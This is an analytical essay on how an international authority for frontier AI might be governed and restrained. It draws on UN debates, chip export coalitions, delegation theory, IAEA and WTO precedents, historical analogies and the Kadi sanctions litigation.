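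The Security Council is the one UN body that could quickly gain stronger powers over AI. Its decisions can bind every member state, and in 2004 it ordered all of them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, but it was a briefing, at which members hear speakers and state their positions.

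The invited speakers asked for more than the UN has. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, which would amount to a form of inspection.

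Governments disagreed about how far to go. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report on the meeting, Shang and Tan (2026) report that France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN, stronger monitoring and a global governance mechanism. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had used his speech to the General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

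In an executive order of June 2026, the United States also ruled out mandatory licensing at home. The order instead sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. CSIS attributes the wider American refusal to a belief that international rules would slow innovation and give China influence. The administration would rather set standards in practice by selling American technology to as many countries as possible.

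China takes the opposite position in public. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and described AI as a shared asset for humanity. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. This commits China to little while the United States refuses, and China could veto any binding Council decision it disliked. China is also building its own organisation. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, which China presents as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

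The most ambitious request from governments came in September, when more than 20 leaders called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Mandatory testing would go beyond voluntary standards, but governments would still have to enforce it. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He also called for independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.

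A vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee that same week shows how difficult agreement will be. The committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so only 43 per cent of participating countries supported it. The draft endorsed the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI could help poorer countries develop, but gave the UN no new power over anyone. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports that the United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its substantive talks had begun.

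The vote is a poor measure of support for an international authority. Russia, which wants controls to stay national, wrote the draft. Norway voted against it, although leading Norwegian figures had joined the September call for a UN-backed institution. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. But if governments divide this sharply over a text that no one can enforce, they are unlikely to agree soon on who should inspect their laboratories.

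### A US-led coalition or joint US-Chinese control

According to the UN panel's report, the United States accounts for about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15 per cent. These shares make the two countries more plausible candidates for Leviathan than a new UN agency.

A coalition led by the United States could control compute without a universal treaty. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI wants the United States to lead a group of countries that would coordinate AI standards. Pax Silica, an existing American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, could be the basis for a stronger arrangement. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the European Union and the Netherlands, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles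 separately.

Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and its stated purpose is economic security. But the State Department plans to fund a system that records where chips come from and speeds them through customs, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. Tanner and colleagues describe the system as a way to make trade easier. The coalition could also use the records to see which countries and companies were receiving chips, which it would need to know before it could cut anyone off.

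Such a coalition would give its members some say but would also hold power over countries that had never agreed to it. China would have the most reason to build its own supply chain and offer chips to others, which would weaken the coalition's control. Unilateral restrictions can also drive away partners. Tanner and colleagues cite Kerry's argument that the Trump administration had damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models.

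Joint control by the United States and China would close most of these gaps, since the two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power in the panel's figures. They have agreed to far less than joint control. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials had discussed sharing risk information and giving early warning of threats. The channel can prevent misunderstandings, but it gives neither government power over the other's laboratories or over third countries.

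If the United States and China went further and jointly decided who could have advanced chips, each might stop the other from cheating, but neither would have much reason to protect anyone else. They could agree to keep the strongest systems for themselves, and the rest of the world would have no say in the decision. Other countries do have some leverage, because the two powers do not control every stage of chip production. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could obstruct a joint arrangement by withholding its companies' cooperation, although either would risk retaliation from much stronger states.

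## Member states as the counterweight

Governments would have more formal control over an international AI authority than most peoples have over their states. They would write its treaty, pay for it, choose its head and vote on its main decisions, and any of them could leave. If they used these powers well, the authority might not need a separate counterweight of citizens.

### The case for governments

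In the formal model, people who have never organised need more resources to build each unit of capacity until they pass a threshold. Governments passed it long ago. They have money, lawyers, intelligence services and diplomats who meet all year round. There are also fewer than 200 of them, and the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member's share of the benefit is big enough to justify some effort.

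The IAEA is a good example of control by governments. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, appoints the director general with the approval of the full membership and decides whether a country has broken its inspection agreement. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. Member governments then negotiated a stronger model agreement, which the Board approved in 1997. It gives inspectors access to more places and information, but lets governments restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. The members gave the agency more power and limited that power in the same document, much as the Red Queen effect would suggest.

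In *Political Economy of State Building* (2015), Acemoglu argued that people concede power to a state when they are confident that they can control it. Similarly, governments would probably grant an AI authority real powers only if they could monitor it, overrule it and cut off its funding.

However, these advantages could leave the authority with almost no capacity. In the formal model's worked example, a society with a strength of 0.8 facing a state with a strength of 0.1 ends up with no state. A new authority would start at least that far behind the United States or China.

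### Delegation and its limits

Political scientists study this kind of control through principal-agent theory, which economists developed for relationships such as the one between a client and a lawyer. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent acting on its behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. Here the member states would be the principals and the AI authority their agent.

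An agent may do things its principals do not want, which Hawkins and colleagues call slack. It can shirk, by making too little effort, or it can shift policy towards its own preferences, which they call slippage. An AI inspectorate would be shirking if it approved laboratories without examining them. If governments had told it to check whether AI systems help people make biological weapons and it began to police political bias, that would be slippage.

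Principals can limit slack by choosing agents carefully, monitoring them and punishing them. They can then give the agent some discretion by setting the goal and letting the agent choose the method. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq could decide which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues judge that the inspectors had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. Across the cases in their volume, Hawkins and colleagues conclude that international organisations are not inherently harder to control than domestic agencies.

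The conclusion applies only to agents whose powers the principals can take back. An authority that controlled the lock on every advanced chip, or that built the strongest AI itself, might keep its powers whatever its members decided. It would then no longer be an agent as Hawkins and colleagues use the term, so their reassurance would not apply.

Their definition of a principal also leaves out the public. A principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it, so the US Congress's power to impeach the president does not by itself make it his principal. By this standard, the citizens of member states would be third parties to an AI authority, able to press their governments or lobby the authority but not to dismiss it. The theory explains how governments might control an international body, but not how the people who live under it might.

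### How an agency gains autonomy

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argue that international bureaucracies gain power of their own even when governments design them to be obedient. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that officials have authority because people accept decisions that follow impersonal rules, and because officials know things that the politicians above them do not.

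The World Bank had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest. For decades it employed many of the leading experts, and it presented its advice as technical and neutral. The UN's refugee agency gained power by deciding who counted as a refugee. Its officials came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, so they saw no need to consult refugees about decisions such as whether to send them home.

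An AI authority would have similar power over definitions. It would decide which models were dangerous, what counted as an incident and which tests a developer had to pass. A government with few AI specialists could hardly dispute those decisions. Reporting to governments might not help much, because the authority would learn more from its inspections than it passed on. Barnett and Finnemore argue that international organisations in general create a new information gap between themselves and states when they reduce the gaps among states.

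Barnett and Finnemore also criticise principal-agent theory. It predicts conflict only if the agent and its principals want different things. But governments write an organisation's mission, so the theory has to assume a difference that it cannot explain. Barnett and Finnemore attribute this difference to the staff's professional norms and daily work. They also reject the idea that states will close a failing body, since many organisations survive years of bad results. Their later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), warns that such bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules.

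According to *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), officials regularly help governments design new organisations, and sometimes gain more discretion in doing so while openly opposing what the governments want. The staff of existing UN agencies would probably help draft the rules for an AI authority, including those meant to control it.

The authority's autonomy would depend on who was trying to control it. The United States and China could check its claims with their own laboratories and specialists, while most other members would have to trust them. And expertise gives officials influence only as long as governments let them in and pay them.

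### Inspectors without access

Member states can play society's role in the corridor only if they change what an international body does while leaving it able to act. North Korea's dispute with the IAEA did not end that way.

North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In 1992 the agency found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and in February 1993 it asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea accused the agency of serving the United States, which had supplied satellite photographs of the sites, and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003, soon after expelling the inspectors, it revived the notice and declared that it would be out of the treaty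 the next day. A month later the agency's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council, with no votes against. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

The agency had asked to see two sites in North Korea, which did not amount to domination. North Korea objected mainly because the agency had found something. The other members backed the inspectors but were unwilling or unable to force North Korea to readmit them. A government that leaves a treaty can always describe the inspections as an abuse, whether or not they were.

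Iran has stopped much of its cooperation without leaving. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that the Board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but has kept them out of the bombed ones and has not provided updated reports on its nuclear material.

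The Board responded slowly. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board demanded access but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. It referred the matter on 9 September by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. A similar referral in 2006 had led to sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against it, and the Arms Control Association thinks action is unlikely because both can veto any measure in the Council.

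Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access impossible. In November he said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. His argument is self-serving, but the United States and Israel are also IAEA members, and they bombed sites that its inspectors were supposed to monitor. Members on both sides of the conflict therefore helped to disable inspection in Iran, and neither side did so to restrain the agency.

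### Blocking, withholding and leaving

The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes closer to a case of restraint. Its Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal in a trade dispute. Every WTO member has to agree to an appointment, and the United States has refused for years, so the body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

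The United States accuses the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In delegation theory, this is a complaint about slippage. A member might well be right to raise it. But WTO members can adopt binding interpretations of their agreements by a three-quarters majority, which would correct the law and leave the appeal system working. The United States would have needed support from other members to do that, whereas it could block appointments alone.

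The United States' refusal also protects it from binding rulings. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to rule on new American duties on Brazilian exports. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling will not become binding. Some governments have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, which restores part of the system, but the United States has not joined them.

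Members can also withhold money. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), using figures from a Congressional Research Service report, reports that $1.31 billion of the total was owed to the UN's regular budget at the end of September 2026, equal to 38 per cent of that budget for the year. The rest was for peacekeeping.

Withholding money is a blunt way to correct an organisation. Congress decided in 1994 to pay no more than 25 per cent of peacekeeping costs, but the UN's formula now charges the United States about 26 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* explains that the US debt therefore grows each year, even if the government has no new complaint. Cuts can also affect work that the government values. Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) says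 that two agencies reportedly face limits on their American funding, although the State Department had said they directly advance US national security.

The broadest American action came on 7 January 2026, when President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites national interests, security, prosperity and sovereignty. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the accompanying fact sheet also accused many of the bodies of promoting "global governance".

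Few of the 66 organisations had much power over anyone. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, as well as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. The IAEA, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, is not on the list. If states left organisations to escape domination, the list should contain the most powerful ones. It seems to reflect what the administration thinks of the subjects they cover and how little it would lose by leaving.

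In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying to complain. Managers can learn from departures that something is wrong, but departures can also remove the members who would have pushed hardest for improvement. The organisations on the American list lose both a critic and its funding, and the remaining members have fewer resources to repair them.

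These cases probably make control by states look worse than it is, because open conflicts attract more attention than quiet corrections. Officials who want a proposal to pass often adjust it before the vote to suit the governments whose support they need. Still, when a disagreement is serious, it is much easier for a single government to stop an international body than to improve it.

### The exit dilemma

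If members of an AI authority can leave freely, it cannot stop a government that is determined to build a dangerous system. If they cannot leave, they lose their main protection against the authority. A little algebra makes the trade-off clearer. Let G be what a government would gain by developing AI outside the authority's rules, H the harm the authority does to it through abuses of power, and P the price of leaving. The government leaves if

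G + H > P

To keep a determined developer inside, the authority needs P to be greater than G, but it can then harm that member by up to P − G without losing it. Suppose that P is 10, and that G is 8 for a country with frontier laboratories and 1 for a country without them. The authority could impose harm of 2 on the first country and 9 on the second. If members raised P to 20 to stop a more tempting breakthrough from drawing a developer out, those figures would rise to 12 and 19. Any general penalty for leaving therefore makes it easier for the authority to abuse its members as well as to enforce its rules, and the countries with the least AI are the most exposed.

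A member could still vote against the authority or refuse to pay, but threatening to do so would also be less effective if everyone knew that the member would lose too much by leaving.

#### Notice periods

To withdraw from the NPT, a state must give three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea treated most of the notice period as already served because its 1993 notice had been a day from taking effect. A government that respects the rule can still prepare while it is a member and give notice when it is ready.

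A longer notice period would give other governments more time to negotiate or retaliate, if inspectors stayed until the end. It would also give the authority more time to punish the departing member. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and the authority cut off a country's supplies on the day it gave notice, the country's share would halve during a one-year wait. If the authority could also disable chips remotely, the country might be unable to wait out the notice period.

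#### Penalties

Fines are hard to collect from a government that has left an international organization. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for that year. Trump gave notice in 2025, and the notice period ended in January 2026 with dues unpaid. A fine would also be unlikely to deter a government that expected a decisive lead in AI.

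Suppliers could instead take back what they had sold. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand its return if the buyer left its inspection agreement. A reactor is hard to return, but a supplier of locked chips could stop renewing their licences. This would make the penalty credible, but it would also give whoever held the keys the same power over members that had done nothing wrong.

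#### Loss of chip supply

Refusing to sell new chips would be less drastic. It would slowly deter countries that import all their chips, but it would work poorly against the United States unless Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to confront the country they rely on for much of their security.

The authority would also lose far more from some departures than from others. According to the UN panel's figures on the largest AI supercomputers, it would lose sight of about 75 per cent of their computing power if the United States left. If every country except the United States and China left, it would still cover about 90 per cent.

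#### Leaving the authority but not the inspections

A better rule might make the penalty for leaving depend on what a government does afterward. A country could give up its vote and escape the authority's licensing decisions, but keep its chip supply as long as it admitted inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, yet all three let the IAEA inspect particular nuclear facilities. In the inequality above, continued inspection reduces G, because a government gains less by leaving if others can see a dangerous training run and respond. P could then be lower, and so could the harm that members must tolerate.

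This arrangement would not help a country that objected to the inspections themselves, for instance because inspectors had stolen its model weights. Somebody would also have to judge whether a country that had left was still complying, and a court or review panel could do that only if the chip suppliers accepted its rulings.

### Swiss cantons, Montenegrin clans and Prussian estates

Acemoglu and Robinson compare three places where strong local groups faced a weak central power. They use these histories to explain states, so applying them to an international authority is an inference. The Swiss case also needs some reinterpretation, because they describe it mainly as a struggle between local communities and feudal lords, whereas here the cantons stand for the member states and the Confederacy for the international authority.

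In 1291 the cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden promised to defend one another and settle disputes by agreed means. They also refused to accept any judge who had bought the office or came from outside. Oaths and public assemblies helped ordinary men act together. The alliance defeated Habsburg armies in 1315 and 1386. Other cantons joined, and after 1415 delegates from all the cantons began to meet regularly. Acemoglu and Robinson think that the Habsburg threat persuaded otherwise independent communities to accept some central authority.

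Montenegro's clans also had a powerful enemy, the Ottoman Empire, and fighting it led them to cooperate a little more. But they would not let a ruler tax them or suppress their feuds. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted and declared themselves an independent state. A member of one of those clans assassinated him in 1860. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the difference between Switzerland and Montenegro mostly to the fact that the Swiss had inherited some central institutions from earlier empires, while the Montenegrins had none.

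Governments today look more like the clans. Acemoglu's slides describe modern Lebanon in similar terms. Its religious communities had their own militias and services, and when he gave the lecture, its parliament had not approved a budget for eight years. Each community was strong enough to stop the state from growing, and none wanted another to control it. An AI authority whose members all had a veto might end up with as little power as the Lebanese state.

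The Swiss comparison is more hopeful, but it depends on two conditions that an AI treaty might not meet. First, leaving the alliance was dangerous for a canton because it would have faced the Habsburgs alone. A government that leaves an AI treaty might gain an advantage while everyone shares the risk. Second, the cantons were largely self-governing, so when one restrained the Confederacy, its people often had some say. Many governments that would sit on the board of an AI authority do not answer to their people in this way.

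The cantons also lost the freedom to break away. In 1845 seven of them, including the Confederacy's three founders, formed a separate league. The Confederacy's army defeated it in 1847, and a new constitution created a federal state the following year. Voters could then restrain that state through elections, and the cantons kept wide powers. If an AI authority stopped its member states from leaving, it would have no voters to restrain it instead.

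Prussia's history shows how the terms on which members fund an authority can weaken them. In 1653 the representative assembly of Brandenburg, known as the Estates, granted the ruler Frederick William 530,000 thalers over six years. The money would be collected by him rather than by the Estates, and the nobles were exempted from tax. He used the arrangement to build a staff of officials, then taxed without consent and took away the Estates' militias. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. If an AI authority could collect its own fees and won over its strongest members by exempting them from its rules, the remaining members might have no way to object.

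A constrained authority need not stay weak. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that Swiss taxes came to about 10 per cent of national income in 1860, twice the Prussian share. The estimate is rough because they had no cantonal tax figures for that period and worked backwards from much later ones. But it fits their claim that people will pay more to a state they can control.

### Powerful and weak members

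In the formal model, society is a single player, but an AI authority would have many member states, and some would restrain it far more than others. One government has kept the WTO's Appellate Body empty against the wishes of 132 others. At the World Bank, the United States alone has enough votes to block a change to the founding agreement.

Powerful states can also remove officials they dislike. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members had unanimously given him a second term. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contribution. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have weakened the American case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later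 ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

When an authority threatens every member state alike, one strong member is enough to prevent it from becoming despotic, and the rest benefit from that member's vigilance. Supporters of control by states could offer this reply, but it fails when the strong member is content with an abuse or asks for it. For example, an AI authority might refuse licences to laboratories in poorer countries while approving every American application, and Washington would have no reason to intervene. By Pettit's test, those countries would be at the mercy of both the authority and the United States.

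Weaker states could protect themselves somewhat by voting together, as the 132 did at the WTO. Requiring broad majorities for coercive decisions would help them more than a right to leave, since their departure would have little effect on the authority. But Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when voting rules do not match the distribution of power. Strong states would therefore be less likely to join a treaty that gave weak members more say.

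### Governments and their own societies

Governments may also use an international body to escape restraint at home. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Why the European Community Strengthens the State* (1994) that international cooperation shifts power within a country towards the executive, because ministers control which proposals are considered, the procedures for approving them, information about the negotiations, and the arguments that justify the result. Parliament then receives a finished agreement that it can accept or reject but not easily amend.

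A government could use an AI treaty to get around its own parliament. Suppose it wanted to monitor everyone who rented large amounts of computing power, and parliament had refused. Its diplomats could help write the requirement into the treaty, and its ministers could then present it at home as an international obligation. The measure might be justified, but opponents would have to challenge a whole agreement on AI safety to remove it. In corridor terms, the international authority would have strengthened the state against society inside a member country, and that state would still count as part of the counterweight to the authority.

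The effect is not inevitable. Moravcsik himself later argued, with Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), that international organisations can improve democracy at home by limiting special interests, protecting minorities and bringing better information into public debate. A parliament can also insist on seeing drafts and instructing negotiators before they sign, but these protections depend on parliaments already being strong.

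Executives can also control withdrawal. The US Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, but Trump ordered the country's withdrawal in January 2026 without another vote. If an AI treaty worked the same way, a single leader could decide whether a country restrained the authority, abandoned it or left it alone.

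## Treaty rules, courts and review bodies as the counterweight

Governments tend to restrain an international body when it threatens their own interests. A company or small country without powerful allies may need a court, which can hear its complaint whether or not it has influence. But the corridor theory gives a reason to doubt this protection. If Acemoglu is right that liberty comes from mobilised people rather than clever institutional design, legal limits on an AI authority would last only while somebody outside it could enforce them.

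### Legal limits on international bodies

An international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, plus any others it needs to use them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO) about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside the WHO's work. An AI authority whose treaty covered only catastrophic risks would likewise have no right to rule on copyright. But the ICJ noted in 1962 that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its acts are valid, so each organ must, at least at first, decide the limits of its own powers.

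A treaty can also divide work among separate organs. The officials who inspect a laboratory might have no say in punishing it, and other people might hear its appeal. This protects the laboratory from an inspector's mistakes or grudges. It gives less protection against an aim that all the organs share. If the same few governments appoint everyone, the officials may collude instead of checking one another, much as Enkidu befriended Gilgamesh, the king he was created to restrain.

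*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) uses the term "global administrative law" for the mechanisms, principles and practices that hold global regulators to account by making them act openly, consult those affected, give reasons, stay within the law and submit to review. National administrative law provides the same kind of protection, for example to a shopkeeper who asks a court to overturn the refusal of a licence. The duty to give reasons supports the other protections, since nobody can challenge a decision effectively without knowing the grounds for it. Some organisations also have an ombudsperson, who investigates complaints but can usually only recommend a remedy.

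When Kingsbury and colleagues wrote, protection was very uneven. An athlete accused of doping could get a hearing, written reasons and an appeal to an independent tribunal, but someone seeking refugee status from the UN refugee agency could get only an internal review of its decision.

Kingsbury and colleagues describe two ways to fill the gaps. National courts and parliaments can apply their own standards to global decisions that take effect in their countries, or international bodies can set up their own review procedures, as the World Bank did with its Inspection Panel. The first method could make common rules unworkable if every country demanded something different. Powerful states tend to resist the second because it would reduce their informal influence over decisions. Kingsbury and colleagues also take seriously the objection that better procedures could make an unfair institution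 look legitimate, and that people in rich countries would use them most.

### The Kadi case

In 1999 the Security Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's funds, and the next year it extended the order to associates of Osama bin Laden. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list of names. On 17 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. Two days later the European Commission copied his name into EU law, which froze his assets across the Union, though nobody had given him a hearing or shown him any evidence.

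The UN offered him little help. Even after some reforms, a listed person could ask the committee for removal but could not argue the case. Only the government of his country of citizenship or residence could comment on the request. The committee did not have to explain a refusal. It decided by consensus, so any member could keep a name on the list.

Kadi therefore sued the EU's institutions. In 2005 the EU's General Court ruled that it could review a regulation carrying out a Security Council decision only against the few rules of international law from which no state may ever depart. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. Its judgment, reproduced in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), held that the EU regulation, like any other EU law, had to respect fundamental rights, but did not review the Security Council's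 resolution itself.

The Court accepted that the EU could freeze the money without warning, since a warning would have let Kadi move it. But it held that the EU should have told him the reasons soon afterwards and let him reply. The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and to Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure before either of them could move the money.

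The Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again, and while that case was pending, the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. People on the list can apply to it directly.

At first the committee could remove a name only by consensus. The Council changed this in 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council. According to the UN Security Council's notice, the committee removed Kadi on 5 October 2012 after considering the Ombudsperson's report on him. The EU did the same later that month.

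The last European judgment came when Kadi was already off both lists. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) explains that the burden of proof was on the EU. One well-founded reason would have been enough to keep him on the list, but the EU had produced no evidence for any of its reasons. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that the Commission had nothing to produce except the UN's summary.

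It is hard to say how far the 2008 judgment caused the Security Council's reforms, because several European governments had been asking for fairer procedures for years. Kingsbury and colleagues describe an earlier case in which three Swedish citizens of Somali descent challenged their listing in the EU's courts. The committee took two of them off the list and created its first removal procedure before the judges had ruled on whether the listing was lawful. But the Council was aware of the litigation. Its *Resolution 2253 (2015)* acknowledges "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the way states carried out the sanctions.

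The Ombudsperson's office had completed 108 cases by 2024 (United Nations, 2024), but it remains a modest check because it covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State and depends heavily on one person. When the Ombudsperson resigned in 2021, the office had to submit two reports early (United Nations, 2021). In its final Kadi ruling, the Court still did not consider the UN procedure effective judicial protection, according to a summary in Opinio Juris' *The ECJ's New Appeal Judgment on Kadi* (2013).

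### Where the judgment got its force

The Security Council controls no banks, so it needed governments and the EU to freeze Kadi's money. European banks and officials already obeyed EU law, so the Court could release the money by annulling an EU regulation, without requiring any action from the Security Council.

It also had support in other countries. The UK Supreme Court struck down British measures on frozen assets in January 2010. Tzanakopoulos (2013), in *Falling Short*, predicted that national courts would keep reviewing such measures for as long as the UN's own procedures fell below judicial standards. European governments therefore faced repeated conflicts between their duties to the UN and their own law, which gave them a reason to press for changes at the UN.

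The Court had no power beyond EU law. Kadi stayed on a separate US sanctions list until November 2014, according to Global Sanctions' *Yassin Kadi removed from US sanctions after 13 years* (2014).

In Bosnia, by contrast, a foreign official was able to ignore a court. The High Representative, who oversees the peace settlement there, could impose laws and dismiss politicians. In 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled that it could review laws he imposed in place of the national authorities, a decision that Kingsbury and colleagues call a landmark. In 2006 it went further and held that people he had dismissed needed some way to challenge their dismissal. In 2007 the High Representative responded by forbidding Bosnian institutions to create one. He could do this because he had power over the officials who would have carried out the court's ruling.

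An AI authority could resemble either case, depending on how it enforced its decisions. If it cut off a laboratory by asking the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to block sales, courts in those countries could examine the order. If it held the key to locked chips, it could let the laboratory's licence lapse without asking anyone. It would then depend less on both member governments and their courts.

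Relying on national courts would also favour countries with chip companies. A Dutch judge could order ASML to resume deliveries, while a Kenyan judge who found the same decision unlawful would have no supplier to command.

### Immunity from lawsuits

Kadi could sue the EU because its treaties let him. Most international organisations have some immunity from national courts. Without it, American judges could end up controlling an AI authority headquartered in New York. But immunity can leave people with nowhere to complain.

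A 1946 convention protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity, but also requires it to provide a suitable way to settle private claims. In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal whose sewage had contaminated a river. Nearly 10,000 people died. Lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. The UN replied in 2013 that it could not receive the claims because they would require a review of political and policy matters.

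The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN had forfeited its immunity by failing to provide another way to settle their claims. The US government supported the UN, and the trial court dismissed the case in 2015. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016, ruling that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had met that obligation. Later that year, after a long campaign and severe criticism from a UN human rights expert, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and announced a plan worth about $400 million. Governments contributed only a small part of the money. Public pressure had achieved more than the lawsuit, but the victims did not get the compensation they had sought.

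*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* seemed to offer more hope. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations* (2019), farmers, fishermen and villagers in Gujarat, India, sued the corporation, part of the World Bank Group, for financing a power plant that they said had polluted their surroundings. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. The corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945, while the plaintiffs argued that it meant the narrower immunity governments have now, which does not cover many commercial activities.

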